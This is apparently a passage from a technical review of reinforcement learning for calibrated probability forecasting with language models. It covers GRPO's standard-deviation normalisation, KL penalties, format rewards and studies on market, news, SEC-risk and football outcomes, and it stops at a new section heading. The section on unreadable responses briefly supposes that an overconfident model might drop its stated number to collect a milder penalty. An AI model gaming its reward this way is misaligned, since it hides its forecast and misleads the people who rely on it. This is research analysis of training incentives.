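A proper reward makes the honest probability the best report on average, but a model learns to report it only if the training algorithm preserves that average. The original GRPO doesn't, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In mathematics, where each question has one fixed answer, this mainly changes the weight of each question. But in forecasting, where similar questions can have different outcomes, it can change which probability the model learns to report.

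### Two forecasts of the same event

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a group consists of two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecast. The 70% forecast has the same advantage with the opposite sign.

| Outcome | How often | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.04 | +1 |
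| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without division, the overconfident forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses four times as much when it doesn't, so the honest forecast wins on average. With division, the gain and the loss are the same size, and the overconfident forecast wins because the event usually happens. By the same reasoning, 99% would beat 90%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that division in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

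### The derivation for larger groups

Bereket and Leskovec derived the approximate effect of division in large groups. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they all face the same outcome. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for reporting q when the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward when it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average rewards in those two cases. The true advantage of reporting q is then

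A(q) = p[r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[r(q, 0) − μ₀].

Subtracting the group's average reward gives (G − 1)/G times this quantity in expectation, where G is the number of responses in the group. The factor is slightly below 1 because the average includes each response's own reward. This factor is the same for every response, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives approximately

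p[r(q, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p)[r(q, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of a group's rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. The approximation ignores the link between a group's average reward and its standard deviation. The formula above also leaves out a small constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is σ₁ if the event happens and σ₀ if it doesn't. This does no harm when σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, as they are when the model's reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When the reports gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁. For example, reports of 80% and 90% differ in Brier reward by 0.03 if the event happens and by 0.17 if it doesn't. Dividing by the larger σ₀ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so the reports become more extreme. This widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁, which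 shrinks the penalty further.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Suppose all the reports lie close to some value m. Raising a report slightly increases the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − m if the event happens and reduces it in proportion to m if it doesn't. Without division, the two effects balance when

p(1 − m) = (1 − p)m,

which means m = p. But σ₁ and σ₀ are also proportional to 1 − m and m, so division cancels these factors and leaves a net push of

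p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The push no longer depends on the current report. It moves the report up to the highest probability the model can write if p is above one half, and down to the lowest if p is below one half. Every smooth, strictly proper score has the same ratio of slopes, so the calculation also applies to the logarithmic score.

### Experiments with random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own random rate of Yes answers. In place of a real language model, they used a table of adjustable scores to choose one of 99 tokens, which stood for probabilities from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithmic score.

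With the original GRPO, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a rate below one half and 99% for every category with a rate above it. It was 99% sure of the more likely outcome and right 75.1% of the time, and the gap of 0.239 is exactly its ECE.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on real biological data. Each prompt listed one gene and 15 others that mark a pattern of activity in cells, and the model estimated how likely it was that suppressing the first gene would strongly affect the pattern. The correct answers came from a large laboratory screen. Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of strong and negligible effects, and tested the model on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training. They sampled four responses per prompt and again used the logarithmic score.

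They compared GRPO with PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Neither divides by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Simulated data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
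| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. AUROC fell because a model that writes only 1% or 99% can't rank a 60% event below a 95% one.

The figure of 0.292 is the result of prolonged training with division, not the best that such training can produce. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms. They took the original GRPO model from the same point in training, although its validation reward had started falling much earlier.

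Both experiments used the logarithmic score. In an appendix, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages under the Brier score for an event with a 70% chance and found the same bias, but they did not train a model with that score. They suggested that other strictly proper scores would also produce overconfidence and left the proof to others.

Two later papers report the missing training runs. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast events with two or more listed outcomes. They used the Brier score and the logarithmic score as rewards, each with and without division. Under both rewards, division made both scores progressively worse and left accuracy about the same. Most of the damage was to reliability, the calibration term of the Brier score, and the forecasts became too extreme. In *Outcome-based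 Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also used a Brier reward. With division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

With more than two outcomes, the distortion can flatten the forecast instead of making it overconfident. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to pₖ/σₖ, where pₖ is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards if k occurs. For example, if three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the model is pushed towards 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome the favourite.

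### A group of eight on an open-ended question

On open-ended questions, division also interferes with the correctness weight. The figures below are calculated from the reward formula for a hypothetical example in which eight responses each name a candidate with 5% confidence, and one is right.

| | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right answer | 0.0975 | 1.0975 |
| Reward for each wrong answer | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
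| Advantage of the right answer, without division | 0.0875 | 0.9625 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.033 | 0.364 |
| Advantage of the right answer, with division | 2.65 | 2.65 |

Without division, raising w from 1 to 2 makes the signal from the right answer eleven times as strong. With division, the weight makes no difference in this group. The value 2.65 is √7, and Che and colleagues give the general form. When one response in a group of G earns a different reward from all the others, its normalised advantage is √(G − 1) or −√(G − 1), whatever the size of the difference. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance gives 2.47.)

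For w = 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a rare success count thirty times as much, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose seven responses name wrong candidates at 5% confidence and the eighth says "Unknown" at 0%. The guesses earn −0.0025 each and "Unknown" earns zero. Without division, the advantage of "Unknown" is only 0.0022. With division, it is again 2.65, as large as the advantage of the right answer in the first group.

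Such groups are common on hard questions. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, seven independent guesses all fail about 70% of the time. Averaging over all possible results for the seven guesses gives the following advantages for "Unknown":

| | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without division | −0.002 | −0.046 |
| With division | +1.7 | +1.7 |

With division, training therefore reinforces "Unknown" even though honest guessing has the higher expected reward at both weights. A weight of 2 does almost nothing to prevent this. Chandak and colleagues trained without division, so division can't be why their w = 1 model answered "Unknown" so often.

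The bias gets worse once "Unknown" is common. A single guess among seven "Unknown" answers gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so its average advantage is positive only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

Che and colleagues found the same threshold in exam-style scoring with a separate refusal option. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, answering should be worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 82%. When answers are rare in a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation lowers that threshold to 50%, which can make the model answer too often. In their tests on a small decision layer attached to a language model, changing the penalty when answers were rare did not change the direction or strength of training.

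A related problem affects any reward with several parts. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, minor terms such as a bonus for brevity determine the advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes these minor differences count as much as differences in correctness would.

### Reasons to keep the division

The case against division is weaker for questions with fixed answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to it in mathematics because it gives extra weight to questions that are almost always answered correctly or almost always wrongly, where rewards vary little. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and the division by response length.

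The extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions can be modest, and a designer may want to emphasise the hard ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems with eight responses each. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the training signal under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO also raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%.

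Removing division can cause trouble when the reward includes a separate term for correct formatting. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, its output was correctly formatted 76% of the time with division and never without it, while accuracy was about 30% with division and 29% without. But Damani and colleagues also used a format reward without division, and their trained models followed the format almost perfectly.

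In 2025, Turtel and colleagues saw their model sometimes switch between English and Chinese or write broken sentences when they trained it without dividing by the standard deviation. They reduced these problems in a larger run by penalizing foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations. Chandak and colleagues removed the division because they expected more stable updates when rewards vary little. How this change affects probabilities follows from the formula, but its effect on stability may depend on the rest of the setup.

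To put advantages on a standard scale, a designer can divide them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues note is the usual practice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Every question then has the same divisor, so a large penalty still counts for more than a small gain. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward term separately within each group, which would bring back the distortion if one term were a Brier score.

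### Response length

The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two responses both have an advantage of −0.1, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 2,000, each token in the longer response, including the digits of its stated probability, gets only a quarter of the correction. Liu and colleagues found that this division favours short right answers and long wrong ones, and that removing it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

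For a forecaster, dividing by response length also means that overconfidence is corrected less in long responses than in short ones. Bereket and Leskovec trained their language models without this division. Damani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a batch, which gives each token the same weight however long its response is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

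### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

GRPO usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty became common in training on human preferences, where a learned reward is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, so the penalty is unnecessary and wastes memory.

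Another reason to leave out the KL penalty in forecasting is that it makes the model trade off forecast quality against similarity to the starting model, as Turtel and colleagues explain in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules. If the starting model is overconfident, the penalty preserves some of that overconfidence.

The effect depends on the penalty's strength, β. In the simplest case, where a response has no reasoning and the reference model stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is its expected reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A report that is 20 percentage points off has an expected reward 0.04 lower than the honest one. The best policy therefore divides its probability relative to the honest report by about 3,000 when β = 0.005, but by only about 2.2 when β = 0.05.

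The KL penalty has more effect when differences in reward are small. At w = 1, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward only 0.0025 higher than "Unknown". With β = 0.005, the best policy raises the odds of guessing by a factor of only 1.6, compared with about 36,000 at w = 2. So if the correctness weight is low, even a weak penalty can preserve the starting model's tendency to answer "Unknown".

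In practice, models trained with small penalties have been well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 in the gene experiment, and Chandak and colleagues used 0.005 for OpenForecaster. Damani and colleagues used no penalty, and neither did the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues.

### Clipping and group size

Clipping limits how far each token's probability can move, which could bias the reported probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on their simulated data by making ten updates per batch, with a normal limit of 20% and a tight one of 0.1%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation had an ECE of 0.005 at both limits, and the original GRPO had 0.239 at both, so clipping did not cause or reduce the overconfidence. They tested only equal limits on increases and decreases, whereas OpenForecaster used 28% for increases and 20% for decreases, which gives unlikely tokens more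 room to grow.

Larger groups don't remove the distortion from division, since Ye and colleagues derived their result for very large groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a different reward, with a bonus for varied answers, and found that the distortion didn't shrink steadily as groups grew.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, group size matters mainly because a group needs to contain some right answers. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, at least one is right in 19% of groups of four, 34% of groups of eight and 81% of groups of 32. Turtel and colleagues used only four responses per question in 2025. Larger groups take more computing time per question, so a fixed computing budget forces a choice between more responses and more questions.

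*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another small-group effect. If a group of eight contains a right answer, its observed success rate is at least 12.5%, even if the true rate is 5%. The group average is then too high, so the right answer's advantage is underestimated. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of this error but doesn't remove it. The finding is consistent with Bereket and Leskovec, who average over all groups, including those with no right answers.

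### Responses without a readable probability

The designer has to decide what reward to give responses from which the scoring program can't extract a probability. Under the negative Brier score, readable forecasts earn between −1 and 0. A default reward of 0, which is natural when rewards run from 0 to 1, would be a serious mistake because it would give unreadable responses the same reward as a perfect forecast.

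Giving an unreadable response a reward of −0.25 treats it as a forecast of 50%. A calibrated forecaster never gains from writing one, because its expected Brier loss is never above 0.25, but an overconfident forecaster can. Suppose a model reports 95% for events that happen 60% of the time. Its expected reward is −0.3625. Lowering the report to 60% would raise this to −0.24, and writing an unreadable response would raise it to −0.25. Because the two improvements are almost equal, the model might learn to leave out the number instead of correcting it.

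With a reward of −1, an unreadable response never scores higher than a readable one, which gives the model an incentive to follow the format. But one unreadable response lowers the group's average considerably. If seven forecasts each get a reward of −0.2 and the eighth response is unreadable, each forecast gets an advantage of +0.1, whether or not it was sensible. This increase doesn't favour any particular probability, and it disappears once the model follows the format.

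In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues gave missing forecasts a reward of −1 in training but a Brier loss of only 0.25 in evaluation. The milder penalty keeps a few formatting errors from dominating the comparison, but it can hide a model's failure to answer difficult questions. Evaluators should therefore report the share of missing forecasts separately. In the 2026 study, that share was at most 0.27%.

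The right penalty for an invalid response depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, many valid forecasts score below −1, so the 2026 study used a penalty of −8. The worst valid forecast scored about −6.9 because the researchers limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Bereket and Leskovec set the penalty equal to their worst valid score, about −4.6. Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged if valid responses receive no penalty and the model can follow the format without forecasting worse.

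### Settings and signs of trouble

| Setting | Suggested choice | Reason | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Off | It rescales the two outcomes differently and magnifies trivial differences | Forecasts pile up near 0% and 100%, or "Unknown" spreads even at w = 2, while the accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts hardly changes |
| Division by response length | Off; give every token the same weight | It corrects long, bad responses too weakly | Responses get longer without becoming more accurate |
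| KL penalty | None, or about 0.001 to 0.005 | It pulls confidence back towards the starting model's | Confidence stays close to its starting level although the Brier reward is poor |
| Clipping | An ordinary limit, such as 20% | It did not affect calibration in direct tests | Changing the limit leaves overconfidence in place, which points to the division instead |
| Group size | At least eight for hard open-ended questions | Small groups seldom contain a right answer | Most groups on hard questions contain no right answer |
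| Reward for unreadable responses | −1 under the Brier score | No readable forecast can score worse | The share of unreadable responses rises, or stays high, during training |

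## Training on yes-or-no events with one noisy outcome each

A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a single probability. Each event happens only once, so the training data shows whether it happened but not what probability the model should have given. Since 2025, several groups have trained better forecasters from such outcomes, but two other studies report that the method failed.

### The negative Brier score on its own

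Because the correctness weight makes no difference on yes-or-no questions, developers can use the negative Brier score, −(q − c)², by itself.

A designer who also cares about accuracy might add a credit of w whenever the forecast is on the right side of 50%. This credit is the zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery call proper but not strictly proper. Adding it to the Brier reward keeps the combined reward strictly proper, meaning the honest forecast is still the only one that maximizes expected reward.

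The credit creates a jump at 50%. Moving a report from 49% to 51% changes the Brier reward by 0.02 and the credit by w, so with w = 1, the change in credit is fifty times as large. If the true probability is 52%, the move gains a point of credit 52% of the time and loses one 48% of the time, so most of its effect on any one reward is due to chance.

The jump also pushes a forecaster whose reports vary away from 50%. Suppose the true probability is 55% and the model's reports scatter around a central value with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Under the Brier reward alone, the best central value is 55%. With an accuracy credit of w = 1, it is about 63%, because a higher centre keeps more of the reports above 50%. Reducing the scatter would increase the reward further, but training might shift the centre first. Leaving the credit out and calculating accuracy afterwards is safer.

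### How many events it takes to correct an error

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%. Its Brier loss is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. So in 30% of cases, the best forecast gets the larger loss, and GRPO favors any lower forecasts in its group over it.

These mistakes average out, but slowly. Compare an honest report of p with one that is off by δ. The honest report earns δ² more on average, but the difference varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to reach twice its standard error, the number of independent events has to be about

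n = 16p(1 − p)/δ².

| Error in a forecast when p = 70% | Average loss of reward | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 84 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 336 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 8,400 |

Sampling more responses to each question doesn't reduce these numbers, because all the responses to a question are scored against the same outcome. A training step with 16 questions and 32 responses to each has 512 responses but at most 16 independent outcomes.

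The events don't have to be alike if the error is general. If a model overestimates the probability of every kind of event by ten percentage points, every training question helps to correct the error. But if it overestimates only the chance that central banks will cut interest rates, questions about other subjects do little to correct that.

A designer can also reduce the noise by replacing the outcome with a steadier target t. If t equals p on average, then

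E[−(q − t)²] = −(q − p)² − Var(t),

so the honest report is still the best one. A single outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7, while the average of 50 comparable past outcomes has a variance of only 0.0042. But if the past events were ten points more likely than the present one, the model will learn to report ten points too much.

### Training on Polymarket questions

In the first large test, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses. It trained on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket in chronological order. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

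They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, in which the forecaster is given only information from before a cutoff and the event's later outcome provides the label without human annotation.

The final version of the 2025 paper uses a test set of 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Earlier versions used a different test set, so their scores are not comparable. The researchers included only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. Otherwise, the set would have contained too many Yes answers, because a question like "Will this happen by June?" can settle early only if the event happens. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose news revealed later information.

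| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax subtracts a separate baseline from each reward instead of the group's average. Its small lead over GRPO is not good evidence that it is the better algorithm, because the researchers gave it twice the learning rate and combined seven of its forecasts.

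The benefit of the 100,000 generated questions is also uncertain. ReMax scored 0.199 when trained on the original 10,000 questions alone, so the larger run improved the score by 0.009. Part of that gain probably came from combining forecasts, since taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's score by 0.007 in the group's later experiments with a different model.

Both trained models remained well behind the market. Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share per question, on yes if the model's probability was higher than the market's and on no if it was lower, with an extra cent added for costs. The GRPO model made $54 on bets costing $428, the ReMax model made $52 on $433, and o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, and its bets did no better than chance where the market was confident.

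A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price does not reflect. However, even the untrained model made a profit. Some of the last quoted prices may have been out of date and no longer available to a real trader.

### Five scoring rules on the same news events

Under every strictly proper rule, an honest report gets the best expected score, but the rules differ in how they penalise other reports. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether this difference affects what a model learns. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five rules on the same news questions, which covered events 7 to 90 days ahead. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the 7,076 training questions. As in the 2025 GRPO run, they did not divide by the standard deviation.

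Two of the rules were the Brier and logarithmic scores. The spherical score takes the probability given to the actual outcome and divides it by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The other two rules come from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Reporting q when the true probability is p costs, on average,

∫ₚ^q (t − p)·v(t) dt,

where v(t) is the weight given to probability t. A constant weight gives the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight near 12%. Beta(8,8) puts the most at 50%, over a thousand times as much as at 10%.

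The researchers tested each model on 965 held-out questions with five responses per question. The logarithmic score appears here as a penalty, so lower is better.

| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
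| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with the Brier reward improved the Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). Most of the rules differed from each other by much less. Beta(8,8) did worst and hardly improved ECE. A likely reason is that only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts lie at low probabilities, where this rule barely penalizes errors.

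The Brier reward's lead of 0.0005 over the logarithmic reward disappeared when the researchers repeated both runs with three random seeds. The logarithmic reward then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the original lead is too small to show which reward is better. The logarithmic reward was still better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, though its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

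Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that the best reward for balancing accuracy and calibration depends on the dataset and the application. They suggest treating the reward as a setting to tune.

#### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also divided the improvements into parts due to bias, information and noise, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that is related to the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as when a model gives 40% in one response and 60% in the next on the same evidence. The method estimates these parts by fitting a statistical model, so they add up to the improvement implied by that model, which can differ from the observed improvement.

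Each figure below is a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative figure means that this part got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

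More than half of every improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so much of what they learned was that most of these events don't happen.

The Brier and logarithmic rewards reached almost the same total in different ways. The Brier reward added more information, while the logarithmic reward removed more noise. This difference also appeared in the repeated runs. Combining several forecasts cancels some of the noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more. Taking the median of five forecasts improved that model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's score from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A user who can run only one forecast per question might prefer the log-trained model.

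The difference in information may come from the length of the models' reasoning rather than directly from the scoring rule. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as many tokens as the log-trained one. The Beta(8,8) model wrote the most, and it gained about as much information as the Brier-trained model despite its poor overall score. Longer reasoning may have helped both models use the news better. The researchers acknowledge that the runs used unequal amounts of computation. They also ran three of the five rules only once and used the same learning rate for all five, although some rules produce larger rewards than others.

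Turtel and two of the four co-authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose proprietary software built the dataset. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best. Independent evidence therefore matters more for the improvement over the untrained model than for the comparison between rules.

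### Company risks and other events

Some of that evidence comes from Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for the company's model-training service, Tinker. It gives results for two models trained with a Brier reward on only 1,024 prediction-market questions. The table compares these models with two runs from Lightning Rod Labs. A constant forecast gives every event the same probability, based on how often events happen in the dataset.

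| Model and events | Training questions | Constant forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, news | 7,076 | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-32B, company risks | 5,609 | 0.224 | 0.238 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, markets | 1,024 | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3, markets | 1,024 | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

The Thinking Machines runs made two passes over their questions without the severe overfitting that Turtel and colleagues saw in 2025. But progress was uneven. GLM-5.3's Brier score worsened from 0.178 at step 32 to 0.194 at step 48, then improved to 0.159 at step 64. Stopping at step 48 would have missed most of the eventual improvement.

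The company-risk run comes from *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). American companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they rarely say how likely those risks are. The researchers had a language model turn the descriptions into yes-or-no questions and answer them using later filings. One question was whether the betting company DraftKings would report that a change in state law or regulation had forced it to stop operating in a US state.

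Before training, the model did worse than a constant forecast. Training reduced its ECE from 0.142 to 0.029, compared with 0.081 for GPT-5. The trained model's Brier score on 500 test questions was almost the same as GPT-5's (0.1979 against 0.1986), so only the calibration result suggests a real advantage.

Machine-made labels add errors that, unlike the luck of a single outcome, don't always average out. Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of materializing and the labelling model mislabels 5% of Yes outcomes and 5% of No outcomes. Then 14% of the labels will be Yes, and the forecaster will learn to predict 14%. If the test labels contain the same errors, the forecaster will still look perfectly calibrated. The researchers also note that their model predicts whether a company will disclose that a risk has materialized, which is not always the same as whether it has.

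### Two cases in which single outcomes failed

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 40 became a target of 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

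Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 problems and counted how often it gave the original answer. It did so about 75% of the time with the exact target, 67.5% with the format reward alone, and 65% on average with random outcomes. The noisy reward was therefore probably worse than no information about the answer.

In an earlier experiment, Levy trained models on real, already settled events, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every event. Levy had more success using current Polymarket prices as the target. A trained 1.5B model came closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the prices were both the target and the measure of success, so this result shows only that the model learned to match market prices.

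In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping division by the standard deviation in the outcome-based runs and wrote that this weakens their results. But this division may not explain the 50% forecasts, since it normally pushes forecasts on yes-or-no questions towards 0% or 100%.

The other failure involved American football. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate, at each play, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding these forecasts with a Brier score against the game's final result made their calibration worse. The researchers say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and because training made the model's reasoning incoherent.

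Researchers replaced each game's result as the training target with the share of past games that teams had won from the same state of play. To keep the reward from changing the model's reasoning, they either had the model give a probability without reasoning or applied a gradient mask to the reasoning. With the new target and no reasoning, a 7B model became as well calibrated as the betting market. With the mask, the model's forecast still followed from its reasoning.

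A simple table of past results and a much stronger language model with no training for the task each matched the 7B model's Brier score. The forecasts therefore needed little reasoning about the inputs. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information missing from the inputs. Training on an average over past games can't teach the model to use such information, because that average is the same whether or not the quarterback has just been injured.

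### What could explain the disagreement

Noise in single outcomes can't be the whole explanation, since the successful runs had it too. Bereket and Leskovec's simulated forecaster also became well calibrated when trained on random outcomes, though it had about 500 per category to average over.

Football has the added difficulty that every play in a game shares one result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect in a simplified version of the game, where they could calculate the true probabilities. They fitted a standard machine-learning model to 4,101 simulated games with 56 plays each. It was as accurate as the same model fitted to half as many independent plays. Using every play still worked much better than using one play per game.

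Losing half the data makes training slower but doesn't explain why calibration would get worse. Ye and colleagues also found that reusing an outcome can help. Their forecaster did better when they trained it on about four dates per event, scoring every forecast against the same final outcome, than when they used one date per event. On later events, their best model's Brier score, which sums the squared errors for all the listed outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Shared results could still do harm if many plays from one game fall in the same training step, because their errors all push the model in the same direction. Spreading each game's plays over different steps would reduce this risk.

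The kind of error probably matters more. The news forecasters started with a large general bias, which every question helped to correct. In Levy's mathematics experiment, each problem had a different answer, so correcting one helped little with the next. In football, the standard was the betting market's calibration, so even an error of a few points mattered. By the formula above, detecting a two-point error when p is 70% takes about 8,400 independent results, or roughly thirty seasons of NFL games.

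The damage to reasoning may also depend on the task. Under GRPO, a lucky result reinforces bad arguments along with the forecast. In news forecasting, bad arguments should eventually lower the reward because the model has to interpret the articles. In football, a table of past results does just as well, so the model can stop reasoning coherently without becoming less accurate. The difference between the studies may be smaller than it appears. Turtel and colleagues saw broken sentences in 2025 before they added penalties for them, and the comparison of five scoring rules measured the forecasts but not the quality of the reasoning.

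These explanations suggest different remedies. Past win rates suit events that recur in similar form, such as football plays or loan defaults, but do not exist for one-off events such as the Ukrainian parliament's confirmation of Svyrydenko. A gradient mask protects the reasoning but also prevents the reward from improving it. That would be a loss for a forecaster that has to search for its own evidence. When Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence collected by trained and untrained models, they found that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence.

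An experiment could separate the causes by training the same model on football with either final results or past win rates, each with and without the mask. It should use only one play per game and leave out division by the standard deviation. If final results still made calibration worse, neither results shared between plays nor the division could be the cause.

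## Training the answer and the confidence with separate signals

Most of the training runs described so far give each response a single reward, which raises or lowers the probability of its reasoning, answer and stated confidence together. In 2026, several groups argued that this lowers accuracy or trains the confidence poorly. Some trained the confidence with a separate signal, while others kept a single reward but changed what it measures.

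### Does the combined reward cost accuracy?

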